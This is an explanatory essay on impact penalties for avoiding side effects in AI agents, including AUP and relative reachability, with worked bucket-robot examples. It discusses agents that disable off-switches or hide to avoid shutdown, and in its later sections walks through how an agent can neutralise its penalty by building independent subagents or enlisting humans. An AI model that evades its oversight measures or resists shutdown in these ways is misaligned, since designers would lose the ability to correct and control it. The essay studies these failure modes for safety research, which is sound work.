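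All this takes a lot of computation. With ten vases and 100 positions for the agent, there are 102,400 states and about ten billion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is intractable beyond small grid environments and propose using a set of representative states. The formula also penalises only losses. Without discounting, the bucket robot incurs no penalty for walking up to the servers, since it can still reach every state it could reach before.

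### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary rewards, called the *auxiliary set*. If each reward pays 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere, and the agent can't collect it twice, AUP measures the same abilities as relative reachability. But the rewards can also describe broader goals, such as keeping a floor clean. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

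Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i is the Q-function for the i-th auxiliary reward and ∅ is the no-op. The formula contains both counterfactuals, since the no-op is the baseline and each Q includes a maximum over policies the agent may never follow. The absolute value means that gains in ability count as well as losses.

The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying them all by ten would multiply the penalty by ten, although the best policy for each reward would stay the same. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the agent's total ability after a no-op:

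Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward. Scale has to be positive, so this version requires positive attainable utilities. The penalty also still depends on where the zero point of the auxiliary rewards is set. Adding a positive constant to every auxiliary reward raises Scale but leaves Penalty unchanged, so the same action is penalised less. Dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action removes this dependence too.

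In an example from Turner's 2018 post, an agent can knock over a bucket, which paints a square of floor, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The agent has not been told whether paint is good or bad. Its four auxiliary goals are for the square to be painted, for the square to be unpainted, to be in the closet, and to be outside it. Painting the square rules out one of the four, so the average change is 0.25. Entering the closet rules out two, because the agent can no longer paint the square or be outside, so the average change is 0.5. An agent that earns 1 for painting the square still gains by doing so, because scaling raises the penalty to only 0.5.

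### Learning the auxiliary values

The agent does not start out knowing its attainable utilities. Turner and colleagues have it learn them alongside the task with *Q-learning*, a standard method that stores an estimate for each state and action and corrects the estimate after every step:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′.
2. For each auxiliary reward, it computes a target, R_i(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q_i(s′, a′).
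3. It moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) part of the way towards that target.
4. It uses the current estimates to compute R_AUP, then updates the Q-function for R_AUP in the same way. This last function guides its behaviour.

The unintended policy enters the program through the maximum over a′ in the second step. The update for the spilling reward uses the estimated value of the best next action for spilling, even if the robot mops the floor instead. One walk down the corridor can therefore improve the estimates for thirty auxiliary rewards, none of which the robot is pursuing.

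The reward in the fourth step changes as the auxiliary estimates change. Turner and colleagues prove that the process still converges in a finite environment if the agent never stops exploring and the size of the corrections shrinks at a suitable rate. In their experiments, the agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its learned policy for another 2,000, with some random actions.

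Exploration matters because an agent cannot learn the value of something it has never encountered. If the robot has never spilled water on the servers, its estimate for the spilling reward stays at its starting value, which is usually zero, and it receives no penalty for approaching them. An availability penalty learned from experience can therefore miss a rare accident, just as an execution penalty can. One spill in a test area might be enough to correct this, because later updates spread its value back along the route, one step at a time. The designer could also give the robot a model from which to calculate the values, but the accuracy of the penalty would then depend on the accuracy of the model.

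### Approaching the servers and soaking them

With these definitions, we can calculate AUP's penalty for each step of the bucket robot's short route. For now, the only auxiliary reward is the one for spilling, so a position d moves away from a spill has an attainable utility of 0.9^d, and the spilled state has 1.

At d = 3, moving towards the servers has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and standing still has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. The penalty for the move, before scaling, is the difference, 0.0729. The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.081 for moving from d = 2 to d = 1, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 for tipping the bucket.

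AUP gives the robot's whole approach to the servers a penalty of 0.1539. This is slightly less than the rise of 0.171 in the simple version of the penalty, because AUP discounts each change by one more step. More surprisingly, AUP penalises soaking the servers barely more than taking a step towards them. A robot that does nothing now could still pour on the next move, so the comparison measures only a delay of one step.

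Scaling removes that small difference. With only this auxiliary reward, Scale is 0.6561 at d = 3, 0.729 at d = 2 and 0.81 at d = 1, so the penalty for each of the three actions is exactly one ninth, or 0.111, which means it does not distinguish the harm from the steps that lead to it.

Suppose we add an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the servers are running, and that water stops them permanently. If the robot leaves the servers alone, this reward totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it pours the water, it gets only the 1 for the current step. Pouring therefore adds 9 to the penalty. Approaching adds nothing, because the robot could still leave the servers running from any position on the route.

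| Action | Spilling reward | Running-servers reward | Total | Total divided by Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from d = 3 to d = 2 | 0.0729 | 0 | 0.0729 | 0.007 |
| Move from d = 2 to d = 1 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Tip the bucket at d = 1 | 0.09 | 9 | 9.09 | 0.84 |

AUP now penalises the spill heavily, but only because the spill destroys another ability. If the robot could restart the servers with a single action, it would lose one step of running time instead of all of it, and the extra penalty would fall from 9 to 0.9. A designer who cares about the spill itself, perhaps because it wipes data that a restart cannot restore, needs an auxiliary reward that depends on the data.

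The second reward also weakens the penalty for approaching the servers. It makes Scale roughly fifteen times larger, so the scaled penalty for each step towards them drops from 0.111 to less than 0.01. At the same λ, a robot that used to avoid the rack may now walk right past it. Anyone who wants AUP to keep the robot at a distance therefore has to check what share of the total ability comes from rewards that the robot's position does not affect.

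The one-step comparison can hide much larger changes than this. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is on. Disabling the switch at the first step gives a value of 1/(1 − γ). A no-op gives γ/(1 − γ), because the best policy for that reward would disable the switch at the second step. The difference is 1. If disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Inaction rollouts correct this because they compare the values later, when the agent is still on in one run and has been shut down in the other.

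### Why random rewards might work

The designer of the bucket robot chose both auxiliary rewards with the servers in mind. Turner and colleagues mostly used rewards that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. They did so because a designer may not know which ability needs protecting, and they hoped that protecting arbitrary abilities would protect the right one too.

This could work if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Paint on a factory floor, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. If the goal that the designers should have specified is one of these, a penalty based on the others will discourage the damage, even if the correct goal is not in the auxiliary set.

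We can use the three vases to estimate roughly how many random rewards this takes. Suppose each of the eight arrangements has a random reward, and the agent is so far-sighted that its attainable utility depends almost entirely on the best arrangement it can reach and keep. Breaking one vase puts half the arrangements out of reach. The best one is equally likely to be any of the eight, so there is a 50% chance that the break noticeably lowers attainable utility for a given random reward. The chance that it does so for none of five independent rewards is 1 in 32, or about 3%. In one of their grid environments, Turner and colleagues found that five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, and they took this as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated.

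Turner's 2018 post also contains a more general result. If an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it must also change how well the agent could pursue at least one other goal. If the auxiliary set contained every computable goal, every useful action would therefore be penalised. But the theorem gives no lower limit on the penalty, and no real agent can evaluate every computable goal. Turner conjectured that the content of the goals hardly matters for advanced agents, because the ability to achieve any of them depends on power. A later post on TurnTrout describes the underlying idea as penalising changes in the agent's power, and warns that the existing formulas do not fully capture it. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said that when he wrote the first AUP paper he had no formal explanation of why using random goals should protect the right one.

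Purely random rewards become less useful as environments grow. In the far-sighted case, if an agent loses half of 1,000 reachable states, the average value of the best one falls only from 0.999 to 0.998. Another state is almost always nearly as good. The values also become harder to learn, because a random reward gives unrelated numbers to almost identical states, so experience of one state is little help in predicting the value of another.

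Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tackled the learning problem in SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and the agent can wreck patterns of green cells while doing its task. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-function for this reward. It then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps, with the Q-function held fixed.

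On one of the easier tasks, the resulting agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. So a single reward that nobody had designed for the task was useful, though it was no longer random in the original sense. When the researchers replaced the compression with a random projection of the agent's view, the penalty worked well on one task but only slightly reduced side effects on the other three. More auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grids, so the results with four and eight in SafeLife surprised the researchers. They suspected that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for so many rewards that almost any one of them is enough to detect it. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure the correlation directly.

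### What AUP assumes

AUP needs a no-op that leaves the important options open. On AXRP, Turner discussed an environment shaped like a branching tree, where the agent must always move forward and every move closes off some branches. No move there is a no-op, so the penalty has no natural zero. He also expected trouble when an agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on goals it does not know. For small environments, he suggested comparing actions with a policy that keeps as many goals as possible within reach. In the real world, that policy could involve gathering resources, and even in a grid with sushi on a conveyor belt, it would make the agent stop the sushi from leaving the belt.

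The agent also has to be able to learn value functions that look far enough ahead to be useful. With a low discount factor, attainable utility depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, and Turner and colleagues found that ordinary movement then incurred a high penalty. With a discount factor very close to 1, the agent needed much more experience to learn the values. In the box environment, the agent performed best with a discount factor of about 0.996. The right setting depends on how far away the relevant consequences are, which the designer may not know beforehand.

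At least some auxiliary rewards must depend on the things that need protecting. If none of them depends on the state of the servers, the robot can soak the servers without penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest building the set from tasks the agent has already learned. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets could keep those Q-functions for a more ambitious task, and would then be penalised for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment.

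A designer can also add a reward function for a specific ability that must be preserved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests a function that equals 1 in states where the off-switch is still within reach and 0 elsewhere. The paper's version of the penalty averages the change in the expected value of several such functions. The formula has no maximum over policies, so the penalty covers an ability only if the designer has written it into one of the functions.

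*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that all of these rewards measure what the agent could do, not what people could do. Turner's 2018 post uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's, partly because a designer knows which actions the agent has and cannot easily list a person's. On AXRP, he added that people can only have lost so much if they can still correct the agent and the agent can still do the right thing. The proxy fails where the agent's abilities differ from people's. For example, a waterproof robot can still use a corridor it has flooded, but the people who work there cannot.

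## Counting gains in ability, losses, or both

The simplest way to penalise an ability is to measure it at every step and penalise the agent by that amount. Penalising empowerment works this way, and Amodei and colleagues saw that it might lead an agent to destroy a vase to lose the option of breaking it. If the agent in the room with three vases looks far enough ahead to reach all eight arrangements and can affect nothing else, it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment while the vases are intact. Each vase it breaks removes one bit, so breaking all three reduces the penalty to zero.

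Attainable utility has the same problem. Suppose the bucket robot has to work beside the servers, at d = 1, for ten steps, and the penalty after each step is its attainable utility for spilling. If the robot keeps the water in the bucket, its undiscounted penalties add up to 10 × 0.9 = 9. If it spills at once, its attainable utility is 1 on the step when the spilling reward arrives and 0 from then on, because it cannot collect that reward again, so the total is 1. Soaking the servers therefore reduces the robot's weighted penalty by 8λ, and a higher penalty weight λ makes the incentive to spill stronger.

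This penalty can even give a robot a reason to approach the servers when it has no work to do near them. Standing at d = 3 for ten steps incurs a penalty of 7.29, while the penalty for walking up to the servers and spilling adds up to 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71. If a drain were within reach, the robot could harmlessly bring the penalty to zero at once by emptying the bucket there, but it would then have no water for mopping.

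Adding an execution penalty for the spill removes the incentive if the penalty exceeds the saving. For ten steps beside the servers, it must be more than 8. For a hundred steps, the saving is 89, so a penalty that is large enough for a short job may be too small for a longer one. Discounting the charges at 0.9 per step limits the problem, because the charges for an endless stay then total only 9 and any execution penalty above 8 is enough. But this protects only the things the designer has given an execution penalty, so the vases in the next room are still at risk if destroying them would lower the availability penalty.

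### Three ways to count a change

The alternative is to penalise changes in ability. AUP compares each action with a no-op, so the robot can wait beside the servers with a full bucket for as long as it likes without penalty, and spilling saves it nothing. The designer then has to decide which changes count. In the general formula of Krakovna and colleagues, this is the choice of the function f, which is applied to the baseline ability minus the current ability, x:

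- *Losses only*: f(x) = max(x, 0), which relative reachability uses.
- *Absolute*: f(x) = |x|, which AUP uses.
- *Gains only*: f(x) = max(−x, 0).

Suppose a drain is beside the robot at d = 3, and the robot cannot refill its bucket. If it pours the water away, its attainable utility for spilling becomes zero. If it waits for a step instead, the value is still 0.6561, so pouring the water away counts as a loss of 0.6561. Moving closer to the servers counts as a gain. The table uses both of the robot's auxiliary rewards, one for spilling and one for every step on which the servers are running, and leaves out scaling.

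| Action | Change in spilling ability | Change in ability to keep servers running | Losses only | Gains only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from d = 3 to d = 2 | +0.0729 | 0 | 0 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 |
| Empty the bucket down the drain at d = 3 | −0.6561 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.6561 |
| Tip the bucket onto the servers at d = 1 | +0.09 | −9 | 9 | 0.09 | 9.09 |

None of the three penalties does everything the designer wants. The losses-only penalty discourages the robot from losing any ability on the list, even the ability to spill, which the designer would like it to lose. If spilling were the only auxiliary reward, this penalty would discourage the robot from emptying its bucket safely but would not penalise it for soaking the servers. The gains-only penalty keeps the robot away from the servers but adds very little if it destroys them. The absolute penalty covers both the approach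 and the damage, but it is nine times as large for emptying the bucket down the drain as for stepping towards the servers.

A fixed baseline can bring back the incentive to destroy an option. Suppose a gains-only penalty on spilling compares every state with the robot's starting position at d = 3. Each step beside the servers, at d = 1, adds a penalty of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so ten steps add 1.71. Spilling at once adds 0.271 on the first step and nothing afterwards. If the job keeps the robot there for all ten steps, it again does better by soaking the servers. The absolute penalty would remove this incentive by adding 0.729 for lost ability on each of the nine remaining steps.

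With the inaction baseline, counting gains encourages offsetting, because rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt gives the agent abilities it would not have had if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues found that all the absolute penalties they tested with this baseline led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. An undiscounted losses-only penalty did not, because an agent that has rescued a vase can still break it and so has lost nothing. With discounting, relative reachability did lead the agent to put the vase back. Breaking an intact vase takes a few steps, so the broken state is slightly harder to reach than if the vase were already broken, and the agent put the vase back to avoid the penalty for that small loss.

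### Losses and future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues that an agent should preserve abilities its task does not need because people may want it to do something else in the same environment later. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, it cannot put flowers in the vase tomorrow. The broken vase would not matter if nobody were going to use the room again.

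The method turns this idea into an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

extra reward(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one. Each future task is to reach a particular goal state, so V_i(s) is the reachability of that state from s, the average of γ^N. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last. In the paper's experiments, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. The paper argues that these simple goals cover many complicated ones, since an agent that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

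If the only future task were to return to the starting state, the reward would have the same weakness as a penalty for making the baseline state harder to reach. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent collects coins, which disappear when collected, and boxes stand in its way. Once an agent rewarded only for reversibility had collected a coin, it could no longer return to the starting state, so further irreversible actions did not reduce its reward. It pushed the boxes against the walls, where it could not recover them. An agent rewarded for many possible future tasks went around the boxes, because some of those tasks involved moving them.

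So far, though, the method rewards the agent's level of ability, which again gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, one of the method's designers, gave the example of an agent that takes someone's sandwich so that it can still do tasks involving the sandwich.

The paper works through a case with two states, which we can treat as the sandwich before and after the person eats it. The agent can let the change happen or prevent it indefinitely, and once the sandwich is gone, it cannot come back. Call the probabilities of a future task that needs the sandwich and one that needs it gone F(0) and F(1). With no reward for a current task, the agent interferes whenever

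F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

At γ = 0.9, the agent lets the person eat the sandwich only if a future task is at least ten times as likely to need it gone as to need it there. The ratio is this high because an agent that keeps the sandwich can still let the person eat it after a short delay.

To remove this incentive, the method adds a reference agent:

1. The designer simulates the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode for as many steps as the real agent has taken.
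2. For each possible future task, the simulation places one agent in the real agent's current state and a reference agent in the baseline state. Both head for the goal by the best available route.
3. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent earns the reward only when both have arrived.

If the two agents need N and N′ steps, the value of the task becomes the average of γ^max(N, N′). If the reference agent needs five steps and γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.59. If the real agent has made the task harder and needs eight steps, the value falls to 0.43. If it has made the task easier and needs only two, the value remains 0.59, because it has to wait for the reference agent to finish. When the reference agent has let the person eat the sandwich, it can never complete a task that needs the sandwich, so the real agent gets no credit for having kept the sandwich.

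The method therefore counts losses and ignores gains. In a deterministic environment, where nothing depends on chance, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The paper proves that the agent cannot increase its extra reward there by departing from the baseline policy.

The experiments were small, but adding the reference agent clearly reduced interference. In the sushi environment, an agent with exact values interfered in every episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network approximated the values, adding the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. The approximation was less reliable at preventing damage. With three coins and three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the approximate agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent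 with no extra reward.

Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the others. If the simulation draws chance events separately for the agent's run and the reference agent's run, the vase survives in both runs 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time when the agent does nothing. The agent can raise this to 90% by guarding its own vase, so it again has a reason to interfere. The paper suggests using the same random draws in both runs, so that the person walks in during both or neither. A simulator can do this, but it is unclear how an agent in a real building could.

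### Gains and the off-switch

A losses-only penalty places no limit on what an agent can acquire, as long as it loses no ability in the process. If the bucket robot picks up a master key, it may get better at pursuing dozens of auxiliary rewards, but the penalty is still zero. The gains-only and absolute penalties would both discourage it from taking the key.

Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value for AUP with a particular gain in mind, the abilities an agent keeps by avoiding shutdown. Designers have to remain able to correct the agent. Turner and colleagues conceded that the choice still looks odd, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. It can't earn any task reward once it is off, so it has a reason to hide. Hiding lets it keep abilities it would have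 lost by doing nothing, which counts as a gain, so a losses-only penalty for hiding is zero however heavily it is weighted.

The size of the gain depends on how far ahead the comparison extends. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, disabling the switch at the first step is a gain of only 1 compared with a single no-op, but 250 compared with being shut down. A penalty that counts only losses includes neither gain.

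With an absolute or gains-only penalty, the switch's safety depends on whether the penalty is 1 or 250. AUP divides the penalty by the agent's ability after a no-op, which is 249 here, so the one-step comparison gives a scaled penalty of 0.004. At λ = 1, the agent would disable the switch for any extra task reward above 0.004. Comparing with shutdown, which requires an inaction rollout, gives a scaled penalty of about 1. The next table uses this longer comparison, without scaling.

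| Situation | Losses only | Gains only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is coming, and the agent disables the switch | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Shutdown is coming, and the agent lets it happen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No shutdown is coming, and the agent switches itself off | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down. The absolute penalty discourages the agent both from avoiding a shutdown that would have happened anyway and from causing one that wouldn't. A gains-only penalty neither rewards nor discourages switching itself off, though the lost task reward will usually be enough to deter the agent. Experiments also support the argument about losses-only penalties. Krakovna and colleagues found that losses-only penalties with the inaction baseline led agents to disable an off-switch in a small grid environment.

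### When a gain is welcome

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only losses does. Suppose a pipe above the servers is about to burst, and the bucket robot can prevent this only by closing a valve immediately. The running-servers reward is worth 10 if the robot closes the valve and 1 if it does nothing, because the servers would then run for only one more step. Saving the servers is therefore a gain of 9, and the absolute penalty for this reward is the same as for destroying them.

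Not every improvement is penalised this heavily. If the servers are only switched off and the robot can restart them at any time, its ability to keep them running is already high. Restarting them now is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1, so the penalty is 0.9. Penalties on gains mainly discourage help that makes something new possible or that cannot wait.

The valve is an awkward case because, as with the off-switch, something will end an ability unless the agent intervenes. A losses-only penalty allows the robot to save the servers and to prevent its own shutdown, while a penalty that counts gains discourages both. None of the three functions treats the two cases differently, because none includes information about which intervention people would want.

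One reply is to accept this drawback. If the designer has asked the robot to protect the servers, the task reward for closing the valve can be large enough to outweigh the penalty. The designer gives up only the help that nobody thought to ask for. Lindner and colleagues think that very good surprises of this kind may be unlikely but that designers should not ignore them. Giving them up may be reasonable for a designer who mainly fears losing control of a powerful agent, but it is much harder to justify when a mopping robot stands by while a pipe bursts.

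The designer can also choose, for each ability, whether to penalise gains, losses or both. For the bucket robot, we could penalise only gains in the ability to spill and only losses in the ability to keep the servers running. The penalty would still be 0.0729 for approaching the servers and 9.09 for soaking them, but it would be zero for emptying the bucket down the drain or closing the valve. We could also penalise gains in the robot's ability to stay switched on, which would cover the off-switch. This works because we have already decided which abilities are dangerous and which are worth protecting. A designer who uses random auxiliary rewards has no basis for sorting them this way.

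Lindner and colleagues make the related point that a designer using AUP can express which effects are good or bad by choosing auxiliary rewards, but that it is hard to write rewards that do this accurately in every state. The penalty was supposed to protect against badly specified rewards, but this approach makes it depend on additional rewards that may also be badly specified.

On AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. She described an example by Stuart Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they might care a great deal if it is special in some way. The agent needs to know which kind of water it is and why that matters to people. Krakovna suggested building such preferences into the way the measure describes the world, or into the weights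 on the options the agent should preserve. For instance, the future-task method could give little weight to goals that nobody is likely to want, such as soaking the servers, instead of treating every state as an equally likely next task.

She acknowledged the objection that if the agent has to learn human preferences anyway, this may be no easier than teaching it human values in general. She tentatively answered that a separate term for low impact could make the whole reward function easier to interpret. With the bucket robot, for example, a designer could look at the weights and see a high weight on the ability to keep the servers running and zero weight on the ability to flood them.

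## How an agent can avoid a penalty on its abilities

Even with well-chosen weights, an availability penalty measures only what the robot itself could do, because each attainable utility is a maximum over the robot's own policies. The robot can keep the penalty low by staying away from the servers, or by changing what its policies could achieve once it gets there.

Suppose the bucket has a lid with a timed lock. If the robot stands beside the servers with five steps left on the timer, it can't spill any water until its sixth move, so its attainable utility for spilling is 0.9^6 = 0.53 instead of 0.9. A designer would welcome this, because the water cannot get out while the lid is locked. But the robot could instead leave the lid open and block the tipping action in its own software for the same five steps. If its model contains no other way to spill, the penalty is the same, although anyone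 who bumps into the robot could still spill water on the servers. Or the robot could put the bucket on a motorised cart that drives past the servers by itself. If the robot then waits where it could not cause a spill sooner than before, a gains-only penalty stays at zero.

### The red button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong 2020) works through the case of the cart in a small grid. The agent earns 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button. The penalty is based on an auxiliary reward of 1 the first time any robot steps onto a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9 (the argument doesn't depend on the number), its attainable utility for that button is 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43. The penalty counts only gains over the inaction baseline, in which the agent never leaves its starting square, so the agent is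 penalised in any position less than eight moves from the red button.

Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one passes directly above the red button, where the agent's attainable utility would be 0.9, so that square alone adds a penalty of 0.47 before weighting. The long one stays a safe distance from the red button and ends at a one-way door, beyond which the agent can no longer reach it. With a high penalty weight, the agent takes the long corridor, which requires 28 moves, and discounting reduces its reward to 0.05.

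Three loose parts lie next to the agent, which can assemble them into a subagent. The subagent can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine moves. If building it takes five turns, the reward is 0.9^14 = 0.23, more than four times as much as before. This plan earns more than taking the long corridor if building takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty of its own.

When the subagent stands directly above the red button, it could press the button on its next move. But the penalty depends on how soon the first agent could get the button pressed, and that agent is still eight moves away. Its attainable utility is still 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

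This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south!", the agent's best policy for the red button would be to shout, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9 as the subagent passed. A subagent counts as part of the agent's abilities only if it takes orders.

Building the subagent could also change the agent's abilities, so Armstrong has it proceed in a particular order:

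1. The agent assembles the subagent without legs, so that it cannot go anywhere yet.
2. It hard-wires a program: do nothing until the agent is visibly not heading for the red button, then act freely within certain limits.
3. It attaches the legs.

The attainable utility describes what would happen if the agent pursued the red button. The subagent would then stand idle, so its existence doesn't change the attainable utility. But the agent never pursues the red button, so the subagent sets off. The program has to be in place early and be hard to change, because a half-finished subagent that the agent could still reprogram would be a useful tool for pressing the red button.

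If the one-way door is removed, the agent incurs penalties even at the end of the long corridor, because the blue button is close to the red one. It avoids these penalties by staying at its starting square and sending a subagent. Building a subagent can then give a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button.

### From "cannot" to "does not"

The subagent still has to avoid raising the agent's attainable utility. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. The agent's best policy for the red button would then be to wait for the subagent to arrive. As the subagent approached the button, the agent's attainable utility would rise towards 1, and the penalty would rise with it. A heavily penalised agent would therefore send the subagent the long way round.

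So the subagent may pass beside the red button as long as it doesn't press it, whereas the agent may not even go near it. The rule "do not be able to press it" has become "do not press it", which in effect turns an availability penalty into an execution penalty. Armstrong likens the weaker rule to the twenty-billion-questions penalty, which ignores abilities that an AI never uses.

The difference is clearer when a robot gets the auxiliary reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can walk across the button, pause there for one extra turn and continue without triggering the reward. The agent cannot avoid a penalty this way, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would try to collect the reward, and a robot trying to do that would not take the extra turn.

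Whether this matters depends on why the designer wanted distance. If the only danger is that someone deliberately presses the button, a subagent with a hard-wired rule against pressing it may be safe enough. But Armstrong suggests imagining that any robot lingering near the button has a small chance of escaping into the real world. The bucket robot is a milder case. Its designer wanted two spare moves to intervene, and a cart takes those away whether or not it is going to pour.

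The obvious remedy is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but Armstrong objects that a subagent need not have a recognisable set of options. It could be a machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder rolling past the red button. Physics prevents the boulder from turning south and a fixed program prevents the machine, so it is hard to say why going south should count as an option for one and not the other.

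Using a subagent is only one way for an agent to restrict its future actions. If the agent could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could go down the short corridor itself, because it couldn't reach the red button from there. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent might instead persuade a human to act for it. For example, the bucket robot could ask a cleaner to carry the water.

### Baselines and rollouts

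The stepwise inaction baseline makes the penalty even easier to avoid, because a no-op never incurs one. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing for the rest of the episode while the subagent acts without restriction. The agent only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent. If the penalty is calculated one turn ahead, the agent can do this by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns and then act freely.

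Inaction rollouts close part of this gap. The agent does nothing in the simulated run, and it also does nothing in reality once the subagent is at work, so the subagent can't behave well in the simulation and badly in the world. From the moment the subagent is built, the comparison works like the inaction baseline, and the limit on pressing the red button applies again. This fails if the rollouts use a policy other than the no-op, because the subagent could then behave well as long as the agent followed the rollout policy, and do anything once it saw a no-op.

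The two sides disagreed about how much rollouts would catch. A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a stepwise baseline without rollouts is hardly worth discussing, because it misses all delayed effects, not just those of subagents. The comment attributes the rest of the problem to the example, in which the auxiliary reward was given only when the agent itself pressed the red button, and the subagent never went to the button. It says that an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent was built would detect the subagent as soon as it moved anything.

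Armstrong, in a reply listed as *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that this requires a general way to recognise a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. One response was that a designer need only recognise the starting state, which is much easier. Armstrong also wanted building a subagent to incur a larger penalty than the agent would incur by doing the job itself, not just some penalty. This objection is harder to dismiss, because an agent that works alone incurs a penalty for every useful step, while one with a subagent may face a single penalty and then none.

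### Penalties on lost ability

A losses-only penalty with the inaction baseline stands up better. Armstrong tests it in a second layout, where the agent starts 15 moves from the red button, with an attainable utility of 0.9^15 = 0.21. The subagent's parts include no legs, so the agent has to give up its own. Without legs it can't reach the red button, and if the subagent is independent, there are two possibilities:

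- The subagent does not press the button within 15 turns. The agent's attainable utility has then dropped to zero, and it incurs the penalty.
- The subagent does press it. But the button pays only once, so from then on nobody can collect the reward, and the agent's attainable utility is zero for the rest of the episode.

The agent can avoid the penalty only by keeping the subagent obedient. If it can order the subagent onto the red button in time, it has lost no abilities, even if it never gives the order. An agent that keeps its legs can also send out an independent subagent, provided this never reduces its own abilities, but the losses-only penalty was not meant to prevent that.

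An absolute penalty creates both requirements, so the agent's ability to get the red button pressed must neither rise above the baseline nor fall below it. Armstrong compares this to having to carry little cash while always being able to get more, which a person can do by spending their cash and carrying a bank card. In the grid, an agent that gave its legs to the subagent would have to keep the subagent within eight squares of the red button, ready to obey, and also make sure that it took the full eight turns to get there. This design is complicated, and each further auxiliary reward adds another condition. Armstrong still expects a capable agent to manage it in many cases, partly because the agent only has to do better than it would without a subagent, even if some penalty remains.

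The table below gives his conclusions for the different kinds of penalty, first without inaction rollouts and then with them.

| What the penalty counts | Can a subagent neutralise it? Stepwise inaction baseline | Can a subagent neutralise it? Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, as in twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Lost abilities, as in relative reachability | Yes | No |
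| Gained abilities, which AUP also counts | Yes | Mostly |

Subagents let an agent gain more ability than the penalty is meant to allow, but not lose more. This is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit the agent's power. Naiff and Goel doubt that relative reachability is affected so little, because a sufficiently powerful agent has so many actions available that it can do great damage and still reach the states it could reach before. For example, a robot with a warehouse full of spare servers could soak the ones in the rack and lose very little ability.

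### Penalising the subagent directly

The same problem arises for designers who want agents to accept correction. Switching off an agent does little good if it has already built a successor that doesn't accept being switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* lists several things that earlier techniques for removing shutdown incentives fail to ensure, including inheritance, which means that an agent passes on its safe behaviour to the successors it builds.

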